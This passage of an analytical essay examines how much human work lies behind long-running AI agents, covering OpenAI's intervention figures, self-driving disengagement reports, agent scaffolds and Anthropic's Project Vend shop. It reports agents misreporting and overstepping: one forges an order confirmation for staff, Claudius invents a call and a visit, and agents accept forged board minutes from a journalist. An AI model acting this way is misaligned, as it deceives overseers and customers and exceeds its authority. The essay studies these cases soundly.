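Counting completed tasks avoids the problem of idle hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI published estimates of the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose between March and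 October from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

This is rapid progress, and the measure is useful because it links human help to whether the work got done. Some of the rise may be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. Success also varied greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, which is the sort of system that AI agents themselves depend on.

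The hours in these figures are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. Reports often confuse such measures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each human day. OpenAI's figure was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which measured how long the agents ran, regardless of the quality of their results.

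Other companies' percentages may measure something different. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task could qualify even if people intervened several times. At OpenAI, even an unaided task began with a researcher choosing it and ended when the agent finished, so counting such tasks leaves out most of what could go wrong over a month.

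### The precedent of self-driving cars

California has tried turning human interventions into a public statistic. Under rules from 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on the state's roads had to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often they had "disengaged". A disengagement was a switch out of self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

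In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu had the lowest disengagement rate, with 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one per 18,050 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, had 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,219. This was poor evidence that Baidu had the better car. Six events are too few for a stable rate. If disengagements happened at random, Baidu's true figure could easily have been anywhere from one per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000. The companies also drove on different roads, so a company could improve its rate by choosing quieter streets, and each used its own judgement about which takeovers were needed for safety.

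The same is true of AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues recorded five interventions in their whole trial, but a different operator might have counted three or eight. Easier goals would lower the Village's intervention rate, just as quieter streets lowered a car company's rate.

The reports also left out remote assistance. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, reported about one disengagement per 96,000 miles in its 2022 tests with drivers. In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff had been remotely assisting its driverless cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, put remote assistance at 2 to 4% of driving time and said that cars often resolved the problem before the human had looked at it. The two rates are compatible because advice from a remote worker didn't count as a disengagement. Similarly, a count of chat messages can be accurate but leave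 out every approval and repair.

In its first report, which covered driving up to November 2015, Google said its cars had disengaged 341 times in about 424,000 miles. In 69 of those cases, the driver had taken over for safety. Google also replayed these 69 cases in a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them.

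An operator with saved transcripts could try the same with an AI agent by restarting it from just before a steering message and leaving the message out. This would be difficult in the Village, because the other agents and the live web would have changed. It would be much easier with an agent that works alone on files the operator has kept.

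## Separating the model from the software that keeps it going

Automated upkeep is maintenance that people once did by hand, or would otherwise have to do, and have written into the scaffold. Like the AI Village's automatic nudges, it does not appear in an intervention log, so the log can be empty even though the run depended on human work from start to finish.

### What the scaffold does in place of a person

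In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) describe their automated upkeep in unusual detail. They put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island, gave it no task and left it for 30 hours. In the main experiment, 13 separate agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 climbed hills, stacked blocks and laid out patterns on the ground. They report that no human intervened during a run.

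The model often ended its turn and waited for a user, so the scaffold automatically replied each time, "Please don't stop." The scaffold also wiped the session every hour and started a new one. Five minutes before each reset, it told the agent to update its memory files, because the new session would start with only those files.

Cloos and colleagues added these measures because the assistant's built-in way of handling long sessions, summarising the conversation when it grows too long, wasn't enough. After a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idling loops. Hourly resets helped. The researchers expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at long tasks.

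Suppose a student had done the same work by hand. Over a 30-hour run, the student would have given 29 warnings and carried out 29 resets between sessions. That is 58 interventions, or about one every half hour, not counting replies to a model that had stopped. The agents would have behaved the same way, but nobody would have called it a run without human intervention.

The automatic reply mattered more than the resets, because without it a run would have ended the first time the model stopped. A run without resets would have continued, but with less and less happening. Idling may not have been a fault, since the agents had no task. Some wrote that they were resting and answered several prompts in a row with only a full stop. The automatic reply therefore steered the agents to some extent, as well as keeping the loop running.

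In the Village's 40-action memory routine, the scaffold prompts the agent to take notes and the agent decides what goes in them, so the model deserves credit for good notes but not for remembering to take them. When an agent has to shorten its notes, the scaffold also requires that the new version not be "ridiculously short", as Binksmith puts it, so that the agent can't throw away most of its memory at once.

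Other automated upkeep is specific to one model. Besides the reminder about pixel coordinates, the Village's Gemini agents have a standing instruction never to make more than one tool call per response, for example by clicking and typing at once. When a new Gemini model arrives, somebody has to check whether it still needs the instruction and whether it makes new mistakes.

### One-time fixes and recurring oversight

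Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, propose counting the work that ends up in the scaffold separately. Their agents carried out a study in computational materials science, from choosing a proposal to writing the manuscript. The question was how molecules on the surface of a copper-zinc catalyst affect where the zinc sits. The project took about two weeks and 13,679 tool calls, and people intervened 16 times. Fei and colleagues split the total, H, into two parts:

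H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap is one-time capability building, meaning technical corrections that went into reusable instructions for the agents. H_run is the oversight that every new run needs, such as setting the objective and approving changes of direction.

| Intervention | Number | What people did | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Set the scientific objective | H_run |
| Local correction | 3 | Matched calculations to suitable hardware; restricted which processes the agents could kill; fixed a loop in which a restarted calculation kept failing | H_cap |
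| Method constraint | 1 | Set a threshold for rejecting results in which the surface had rearranged itself | H_cap |
| Goal steering | 2 | Widened the thesis; split the paper in two for a time | H_run |
| Approval at a decision point | 9 | Chose the proposal, allocated computing time, accepted some calculations that had not fully converged and signed off the final claims, among other decisions | H_run |

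H_cap was therefore 4 and H_run was 12. Fei and colleagues argue that H_cap shrinks toward zero over later projects and that H_run is the true measure of an agent's autonomy. Even if H_cap did fall to zero, a repeat of this project would still need 12 interventions.

The boundary between the two parts is also unclear. In one of the nine approvals, people adopted a uniform sampling density for the calculations, which became a standing check. That looks like capability building, but the table lists it as oversight. The count of 16 excludes the initial set of skills, which the developers had distilled from human experts.

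Credit for fixing the failing restart is harder to assign. In the main text, MatHarness traces the fault to a corrupted file and writes a rule to prevent it. But the table of interventions lists the fix as a human correction, and an appendix calls it a "one-time human diagnosis". It matters who found the fault because the calculation had been hanging silently while the computer looked busy, and an unattended agent would have to find that kind of fault itself.

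### Whether the one-time part shrinks to zero

If the first project needs K fixes and each later one needs c new fixes, the average over n projects is (K + (n − 1)c) ÷ n. If nothing changes around the agent, c is zero, and MatHarness's four fixes would average 0.4 per project after ten projects. If each later project needs one new fix, the average after ten is 1.3, and it never falls below one. The claim therefore depends on how fast the agent's surroundings change. A single run can't show how fast that is, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they have only one.

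*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) provides a longer record. Helwig, an independent researcher, spent eight months developing a 633,000-line program almost entirely through Claude Code, with a memory system built to keep the work coherent. Much of that system consists of hooks, small programs that run automatically when, for example, a session starts or a prompt arrives. In July and August 2026, the hooks ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times. Of those failures, 84 came in the first three weeks and none in the last 20 days. Most had one of a few causes, such as text that Windows couldn't encode, and stopped once that cause was fixed.

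Fei and colleagues would predict this pattern, but maintenance continued after the failures stopped. During those last 20 days, new measurements showed that one hook was taking 11.3 seconds, against a limit of three. They also showed that a backup model could never have worked, because its output was the wrong size for the index. Both needed repairs, but neither appeared in the count of failed hooks.

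The agent did much of the upkeep itself. It sorted its stored decisions, read a health report at the start of each session and traced the causes of its own hook failures, while Helwig gave direction and reviewed the results. It is hard to tell how much labour this saved, because Helwig didn't measure maintenance time or run the project without the memory system for comparison. Helwig has published a plan for two 14-day tests, one with the memory system's reminders turned off and one without its health check. These would be proper removal tests, which compare what an agent does with and without a particular kind of help.

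Other deployments are much less robust. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that run in containers. Container platforms treat containers as disposable, but the software inside needs its saved conversations and paused work after a restart. Of the 265 systems that needed to keep such records, 37.4% would lose them in a restart and 41.5% would lose them when the platform replaced the container, as it does in an update. When the researchers triggered restarts and similar events in 12 systems, 14 of the 16 predicted failures occurred. An automatic restart can therefore bring back the program without any record of what the agent was doing. Docker, a widely used container platform, doesn't even restart a crashed container by default.

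Mastouri and colleagues also found 122 repairs developers had made to such faults. Only about two-thirds fully restored what was missing, so a maintainer may well have to fix the same fault again.

Fixes can also go out of date. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a scaffold that revises an agent's stored lessons after each task, based on what happened when the agent used them. When the tasks changed, the scaffold corrected lessons that were outdated or too general, and it outperformed rival methods on three benchmarks. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model edits its own scaffold. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, although people had supplied the tests used to decide which edits to keep. An agent running a shop has no comparable test for checking whether a change was a mistake.

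H_cap therefore seems unlikely to reach zero for an agent that deals with live websites, changing software and new models, but the part that people have to do may shrink. Finding and repairing new faults is evidence that the model can maintain itself, whereas a low count after a maintainer has spent months writing fixes is mostly evidence of the maintainer's good work.

### What the Pokémon runs show

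In early 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts to play *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s children's game. David Hershey, the project's lead developer, wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks. Claude had still not finished the game after more than a month, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*.

A Google model had already finished the sister game, *Pokémon Blue*, with more help. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the game from March 28, 2025. Zhang changed the scaffold as difficulties arose, and the agent finished on May 2, after 813 hours. Zhang then started a second run with the finished scaffold and left it alone. That run took 406.5 hours, half as long, and Google calls it "fully autonomous".

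The finished scaffold did a lot of the work. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of it:

- It read information from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text, along with a screenshot.
- Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the play and pointed out mistakes.
- Two more copies, each with a specialised prompt, found routes through mazes and solved puzzles that involve pushing boulders.

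Gemini couldn't read the game's screen reliably, so it needed the text. At one stage Zhang removed the images, and the agent played roughly as well without them. The model did find routes through its own reasoning, producing paths of up to 50 actions, and occasionally 150. Zhang had worked out what the model couldn't do and written code to get around it, though that code didn't play the game itself.

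The drop from 813 to 406.5 hours doesn't measure the value of the finished scaffold, because the second run also used a newer version of the model and there was only one run of each kind. The agent also went through an extra, optional dungeon the second time. The second run shows that the agent could finish without further changes to the scaffold, but not that it could have finished without the changes Zhang had already made. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Joel Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this and later Pokémon wins to "iterative human-in-the-loop harness refinement" and try to automate that refinement.

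Claude finally finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, using Opus 4.7. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, lists what Hershey changed for that model. Claude gained tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and could enter longer sequences of button presses. Recent versions of the scaffold had also dropped some help, including hints for interpreting the images and a second Claude that criticised the first one's play.

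Opus 4.6 had been stuck for months on boulder puzzles near the end, apparently because it didn't recognise the switches on the floor. Opus 4.7 recognised them without zooming in, so the post is probably right to mostly credit the model's better vision. Still, nobody seems to have tried the older models with the new scaffold. Some commenters also thought the longer button sequences made comparing the models' step counts misleading.

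Since Gemini's first win in May 2025, scaffolds have provided less help. Around March 2026, Gemini finished a Pokémon game without the prepared route-finding and boulder helpers, although it could write its own route-finding programs. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, quotes and examines Anthropic's launch page for its later model Claude Fable 5, which describes a game completed with vision alone and no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. In little more than a year, models took over jobs that a developer once had to do for them. This is much better evidence of progress than the halved playing time, because the agent finished without that help.

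### When a different scaffold makes no difference

AI Digest compared scaffolds more directly by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village and running it in a scaffold based on Claude Code, alongside the copy in the usual scaffold. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference in competence. Binksmith concludes that the Village's scaffold probably isn't limiting its agents much, at least compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

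That is a reasonable inference, though it rests on the staff's impressions, and small differences would be easy to miss among 15 agents. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much an agent needs a scaffold, because both copies had a loop, tools, some form of memory and the same people looking after the Village.

Benchmarks give mixed results on how much the scaffold matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks, and attributes 2.7% of the variation in success to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold, and far more to the difficulty of the task. The scaffold mainly affected token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

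These findings can be reconciled if most well-designed scaffolds perform about equally well and a poorly suited one performs much worse. Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding tasks that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With the much newer Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines reached 76.8%, against 77.6% for a far more elaborate one. But a coding task ends before most of the faults in this section can appear, so a scaffold that adds less than a point to a coding score could still affect whether an agent is running a month later.

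### Crediting the model, the scaffold or the maintainer

The cleanest way to separate the model from the scaffold is to try several models in several scaffolds. *MedicalHarness* (2026) writes each score as a sum:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average over all runs, α is how far the model's own average lies above or below it, and β is the same for the scaffold. The interaction, γ, measures how well a particular scaffold suits a particular model, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

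Suppose an old model runs for 2 days in a bare loop and 20 days in a full scaffold, while a new model runs for 15 and 21 days. The overall average is 14.5 days. The new model averages 18, so its α is +3.5, and the full scaffold averages 20.5, so its β is +6. Adding both effects to the overall average predicts 24 days for the new model in the full scaffold, but it ran for 21, so γ is −3. The scaffold added 18 days to the old model's run and only 6 to the new model's. Any share of the credit assigned to the scaffold therefore holds only for the models tested.

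The calculation can't separate the scaffold from the person who maintains it. For a long-running deployment, the following steps would cover all three:

1. **Divide the run at every change.** An edit to the scaffold starts a separate run just as a model swap does, so record the dates of both. If both change at once, as they did in Project Vend's second phase, the record can't show which one helped.
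2. **List the automated upkeep.** For each device, note the fault that prompted it, who wrote it and how often it acts. Cloos and colleagues' entry would include 29 resets per run.
3. **Change one thing at a time.** Run another model in the same scaffold, then the same model in a simpler scaffold, and repeat each run if possible.
4. **Remove devices singly.** *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) does this with a planning agent, removing one component at a time to measure its contribution. Removing pairs is also worthwhile, since one device may cover for another.
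5. **Freeze the scaffold and keep going.** Any decline from then on suggests how much the maintainer's continuing work was worth. The freeze has to last long enough for websites, software or prices to change.

If the agent performs as well without a device, the model gets the credit for that part of the work. If it performs worse, the credit belongs to the scaffold and whoever wrote the device, possibly the agent itself. Repairs the maintainer makes during the run count as interventions on the day they happen, even if the resulting code never needs attention again.

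Few operators will do all this for a run that costs thousands of dollars a month, but the second step needs only a text file. For the agents on the island, it would be enough to credit the model with the towers and the bowling, the scaffold with keeping the agents busy into the thirtieth hour, and Cloos and colleagues with noticing that the agents would not have stayed busy without it.

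## Project Vend: the human work behind an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic reported on Project Vend in June and December 2025. In both reports, it openly describes the agent's failures and mentions most of the human work, but it doesn't state how many hours people worked or how often they intervened. Interviews with Andon Labs' founders and visits by journalists provide some of the missing details.

### Phase one: Andon Labs on both sides of the counter

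In phase one, which lasted about a month in spring 2025, the agent was called Claudius. Its shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic told Claudius in its system prompt that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack, a workplace chat service.

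People at Andon Labs did the physical work. The prompt offered their labour at an hourly rate and their answers to questions for free, so Claudius had a reason to economise on labour. Anthropic published the prompt with a placeholder instead of the rate, so readers can't tell whether Claudius paid something like a real wage for restocking or Andon Labs subsidised the shop by charging a nominal rate.

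Accounts differ slightly on how Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic's report describes an email tool that couldn't send real emails, but *What Is Claude?*, a *New Yorker* article by Lewis-Kraus, says messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs' staff first, which suggests that some were then passed on. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Lukas Petersson described an email that the staff stopped. In it, one of Andon Labs' shopkeeping agents asked someone at MIT for state-of-the-art language-processing algorithms to sell in its vending machine, and offered a budget of $1 million. Most likely, everything the Project Vend agent sent arrived at Andon Labs, where people decided what to pass on and what to buy.

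Andon Labs also controlled the agent's money. Axel Backlund, the company's other founder, said in the same interview that the "bank account" the agent saw was a record in the company's database. People intervened when the agent tried to make a large purchase. Backlund described them as lenient, though they would refuse a $6,000 titanium cube, for example. They don't seem to have prevented ordinary bad decisions. One agent tried to buy five items at about $500 each, got an error because it had only about $1,600, and bought three.

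Restarts are harder to trace. Backlund and Petersson said on another podcast, Latent Space's *Reality*, that they built the first version in about three days, mostly from the code of Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business, and that this made the agent hard to restart. They didn't mention how often they had to restart it, and Anthropic's reports don't discuss restarts.

### Losses and an identity crisis

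Claudius lost money largely by agreeing to whatever customers asked. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Lewis-Kraus reports that one day of tungsten sales in April cut Claudius's net worth by 17%. It also gave out discount codes and some free goods, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Yet when someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

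Customers did try to help. One asked why Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, so somebody would have had to keep repeating the advice.

One failure began on the afternoon of March 31, 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It had also been complaining about the staff's unprofessional tone, apparently because Backlund wrote short, casual replies to its formal messages. Claudius said it had phoned the company's main office to complain. In Lewis-Kraus's account, Backlund answered that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that there was no main office. Claudius then claimed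 to have visited the headquarters in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television cartoon The Simpsons.

The next morning, Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security said someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave customers this explanation and went back to running the shop.

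Backlund and the customers had all tried to correct Claudius and failed, and nobody reset it. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the episode lasted more than 36 hours and that Claudius "reset itself". Anthropic writes that Claudius eventually realised it was April Fool's Day, but Petersson says it took up the idea after someone who had become uncomfortable asked whether the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. If so, a human unintentionally prompted the recovery. Claudius recovered by replacing one false belief with another that happened to make it behave normally, and the confusion might have lasted much longer at another time of year.

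### What people added in phase two

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the set-up during 2025, so the boundary between the phases isn't sharp. Besides moving Claudius to newer models, they added:

- a database of customers, suppliers and orders
- an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item
- a web browser for comparing suppliers, links for collecting payment before ordering, and a tool for setting reminders
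- instructions to research the price and delivery time before quoting either
- Seymour Cash, a second agent that acted as chief executive
- Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise
- a second machine in San Francisco, and shops in Anthropic's New York and London offices.

Backlund told Latent Space that the engineers also split Claudius into parallel branches with some shared memory, because a single agent kept switching between as many as ten conversations.

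Much of this is automated upkeep. In phase one, an employee could tell Claudius that it was selling something too cheaply, and it might forget. In phase two, the scaffold showed it the cost every time. Anthropic considers the enforced procedures one of the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. The comparison seems right because people had watched Claudius quote low prices for weeks before they knew which checks to require.

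Seymour Cash was a less successful attempt to automate a human job. It was supposed to stop Claudius from giving things away, and after it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale. Seymour's arithmetic also needed checking, as in one message that gave a revenue target of $15,000 and current revenue of $2,649.20 but a gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

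### What people kept doing

Anthropic still withheld any means of payment, so people checked every purchase. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* is one of the few independent descriptions of this labour. It calls human oversight "limited", but that seems to understate the work, since people review purchase requests, step in when Claudius gets stuck and do all the physical work.

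It wasn't clear at the time whether Claudius could have managed without the purchase check. In the 2025 interview, Backlund thought an agent could click through an online checkout but would probably need help with two-factor authentication, where a website sends a code to the account holder. By the time of the Latent Space interview, Claudius and Seymour were buying from Amazon themselves through a web browser. They were running on a newer model, so this doesn't prove the 2025 agents could have done the same, but it supports Backlund's view and suggests the payment rule was mostly a precaution.

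Other interventions look more necessary. Staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Seymour had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". One exchange mentions a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes. The conversations used computing power without selling anything, and Seymour took part even though it was supposed to keep Claudius on task. Anthropic eventually stopped them by giving Seymour a more forceful prompt. The agents hadn't reported a problem, so a person had to notice it as well as fix it.

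People also had to sort out who was in charge. Claudius held a vote to choose a name for the new chief executive, and accepted 164,000 votes from someone who claimed to speak for every Apple employee. A staff member, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. According to Anthropic, the project's overseers had to take control back and give it to Seymour. Petersson told Latent Space that the human chief executive resigned the next day. Both accounts may be true, but the overseers would have had less to do if he had resigned.

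Customers prevented two other mistakes. A product engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January. Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with each side compensating the other if the price moved. Another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the deal. Later, someone reported shoplifting, and Claudius began negotiating to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

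In both cases the agents accepted the correction at once, unlike in the argument about Evergreen Terrace, but they hadn't asked anyone whether the plans were legal. Anthropic's staff were deliberately looking for weaknesses, so we can't assume a normal shop would need all of this human intervention. In an ordinary office, fewer customers would try to take over the business, but fewer would also know the law on onion futures well enough to correct the agents.

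Anthropic concludes that, despite the new tools, its agents still needed "a great deal of human support". People handled deliveries, stacked shelves and got the agents out of trouble with customers. Anthropic doesn't quantify this support. Counting only the onions, the job offer, the election and the night-time chats would give four interventions in about half a year, which is a very low rate. If the purchase checks also counted, the rate would rise with every order Claudius placed.

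Some oversight is described only in the interviews. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had started experimenting with blocking some of its agents' messages and having a more trusted model edit others before they went out. He did not say which machines this affected. Backlund described asking an agent for proof that it had placed an order. The agent wrote a fake confirmation, emailed it to itself and forwarded it to the staff. A customer might have waited a long time for that order if nobody had checked.

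### Why the profit is hard to credit

The shop's finances improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent weekly profits from October. The Decoder credits procedures and better tools more than Seymour's leadership, as Anthropic largely does.

That is plausible, but the changes came together, so nobody can credit the profit to any one of them. Some likely causes had nothing to do with the agents. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to earn a profit on tungsten cubes. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. The chart shows the total for all locations, so new shops could have raised it even if each shop did no better than before.

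The profit also depends on what counts as a cost. Anthropic's December report doesn't explain whether the figures deduct the cost of computing, the laser machine or the time people spent stocking the shelves. The report thanks Andon Labs' staff and two people in other offices for keeping the shops stocked.

The cost of human labor could easily decide whether the shop made money. On one day that Seymour praised as excellent, revenue was $408.75, about twice the target. At the 50% margin that Seymour demanded, which the agents often didn't achieve, that leaves about $204. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, this would pay one person for about eight hours, or about four on a day that only met the target. Receiving parcels, etching cubes, approving purchases and reading the agents' messages might take that long, although restocking a fridge doesn't.

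Petersson is more optimistic. In June 2026, Lichtenberg quoted Petersson as saying about the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". But Petersson told Latent Space that models were still "way worse" than a person at the simulated version of the business. Both statements could be true, because people approved the office shop's purchases and fixed its mistakes for much of the time it ran. No one has published a test in which a human manager ran the same shop with the same help.

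### The *Wall Street Journal* test

In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs installed Claudius in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted it, gives the clearest picture of the physical work in an account that To Vima republished. The "machine" was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen. It had no locks, and no sensors to detect what was on the shelves. Stern received and stocked the deliveries, logged the inventory and fitted a makeshift security camera. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't mention any of this.

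The *Journal* first used the phase-one version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7. Claudius stuck to its rules while only a few people could write to it, but followed them less strictly once nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, sent it more than 140 messages and persuaded it to hold a day of free goods. Another colleague cited a fake company rule to get it to stop charging altogether. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away.

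By then the *Journal*'s shop was more than $1,000 in the red. Under Anthropic's published phase-one prompt, a balance below zero meant bankruptcy, but the shop stayed open and moved on to the next version. The journalists returned the PlayStation, and somebody presumably covered the loss.

After a week, the phase-two version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the giveaways, and for a while the agents refused requests for lower prices. Then Long produced a forged company document and forged minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's powers. Seymour discussed the documents with Claudius and accepted them, and everything became free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules because its context window had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, added that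 this model had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use.

At Anthropic, employees talked Claudius into accepting a false chief executive, and the overseers reinstated Seymour. At the *Journal*, a reporter talked the agents into accepting a false board, and Stern's account doesn't mention anyone reinstating Seymour before Andon Labs shut the experiment down. The comparison comes close to an accidental test of removing the overseers' help, and it suggests that their help at Anthropic mattered. But there is only one case of each, and the journalists were trying hard to break the system.

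### Sorting the human work

The table applies the earlier questions to each item. "Needed" means the shop would probably have stopped or done clearly worse without the work.

| Human work | Kind | Where the public could learn of it | Needed or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving goods and stocking shelves | Physical | Anthropic's reports; for the newsroom, To Vima | Needed |
| Playing the wholesaler | Provisioning | Anthropic's first report, though Claudius didn't know | Imposed; nobody tried real suppliers at first |
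| Reading and sometimes stopping emails | Approval gate | Lewis-Kraus and The Cognitive Revolution | Imposed, with good reason |
| Checking and making purchases | Approval gate | Anthropic's second report and CBS News | Mostly imposed, since later versions bought goods themselves |
| Restarting the agent | Technical repair | A passing remark in Latent Space | Needed, but nobody has published how often |
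| Telling Claudius it wasn't human | Steering | Anthropic's first report | Failed, though a customer's question may have helped |
| Adding tools, cost displays and procedures | Automated upkeep | Anthropic's second report | Probably needed for profit, but not to stay open |
| Upgrading the model | Replacing the model | Anthropic's second report | Optional |
| Ending the night-time chats | Steering | Anthropic's second report | Needed to stop the waste |
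| Reinstating Seymour after the vote | Steering | Anthropic's second report | Probably needed |
| Stopping the onion contract and the job offer | Help from customers | Anthropic's second report | Needed to stay within the law |
| Buying the laser machine | Provisioning | Anthropic's second report | Optional, but good for profits |

The information in most of the table's rows was public by the end of 2025, so Project Vend is a poor example of an operator hiding its staff. Later retellings, such as the opening of Lichtenberg's article, obscured the human work.

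For the most part, the agents chose what the shop did, and Claudius did a fair amount unaided. It found suppliers for obscure products, including two for a Dutch chocolate milk an employee wanted. It refused requests for dangerous items, kept its own notes, monitored its stock, set its own prices and held hundreds of conversations. In phase two it reliably found goods, priced them above cost and completed sales when customers dealt with it honestly. Clothius designed merchandise that sold well, and its most popular product was a branded stress ball.

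It is unclear whether Claudius could have kept the shop open without the people restocking the machine. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked what it would do if they went on strike. Backlund thought it could "definitely figure it out" and said it had already tried a couple of times to dismiss Andon Labs and find someone else. In phase one, however, any email it wrote to a rival restocking firm would presumably have gone to Andon Labs instead.

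## Shops, cafés and companies run by AI since Project Vend

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses managed by AI agents, which had to pay rent and look after staff. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, managed Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini at first, managed a café in Stockholm. Both agents could hire their own workers, whereas Claudius could only threaten to replace the people who restocked its fridge.

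### What the agents did and what Andon Labs supplied

Some public descriptions give people almost no role. *Andon Labs*, the company's entry in the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* describes Luna as having complete control and the founders as free to sit back and observe. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told Euronews (2026) that at the café "everything in the background is by an AI".

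The agents did a lot, and their work was more varied than anything Claudius had been asked to do. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the shop's brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. Luna also found painters on Yelp, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Landymore (2026) describes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* how Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

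| Task | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Furnished and decorated the shop through contractors | Andon Labs signed both leases |
| Money | Decided what to buy and what to charge | Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and Mona 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) |
| Permits | Mona applied for the café's permits | Two employees' names appeared on emails that Mona wrote to regulators |
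| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs became the shop workers' legal employer |
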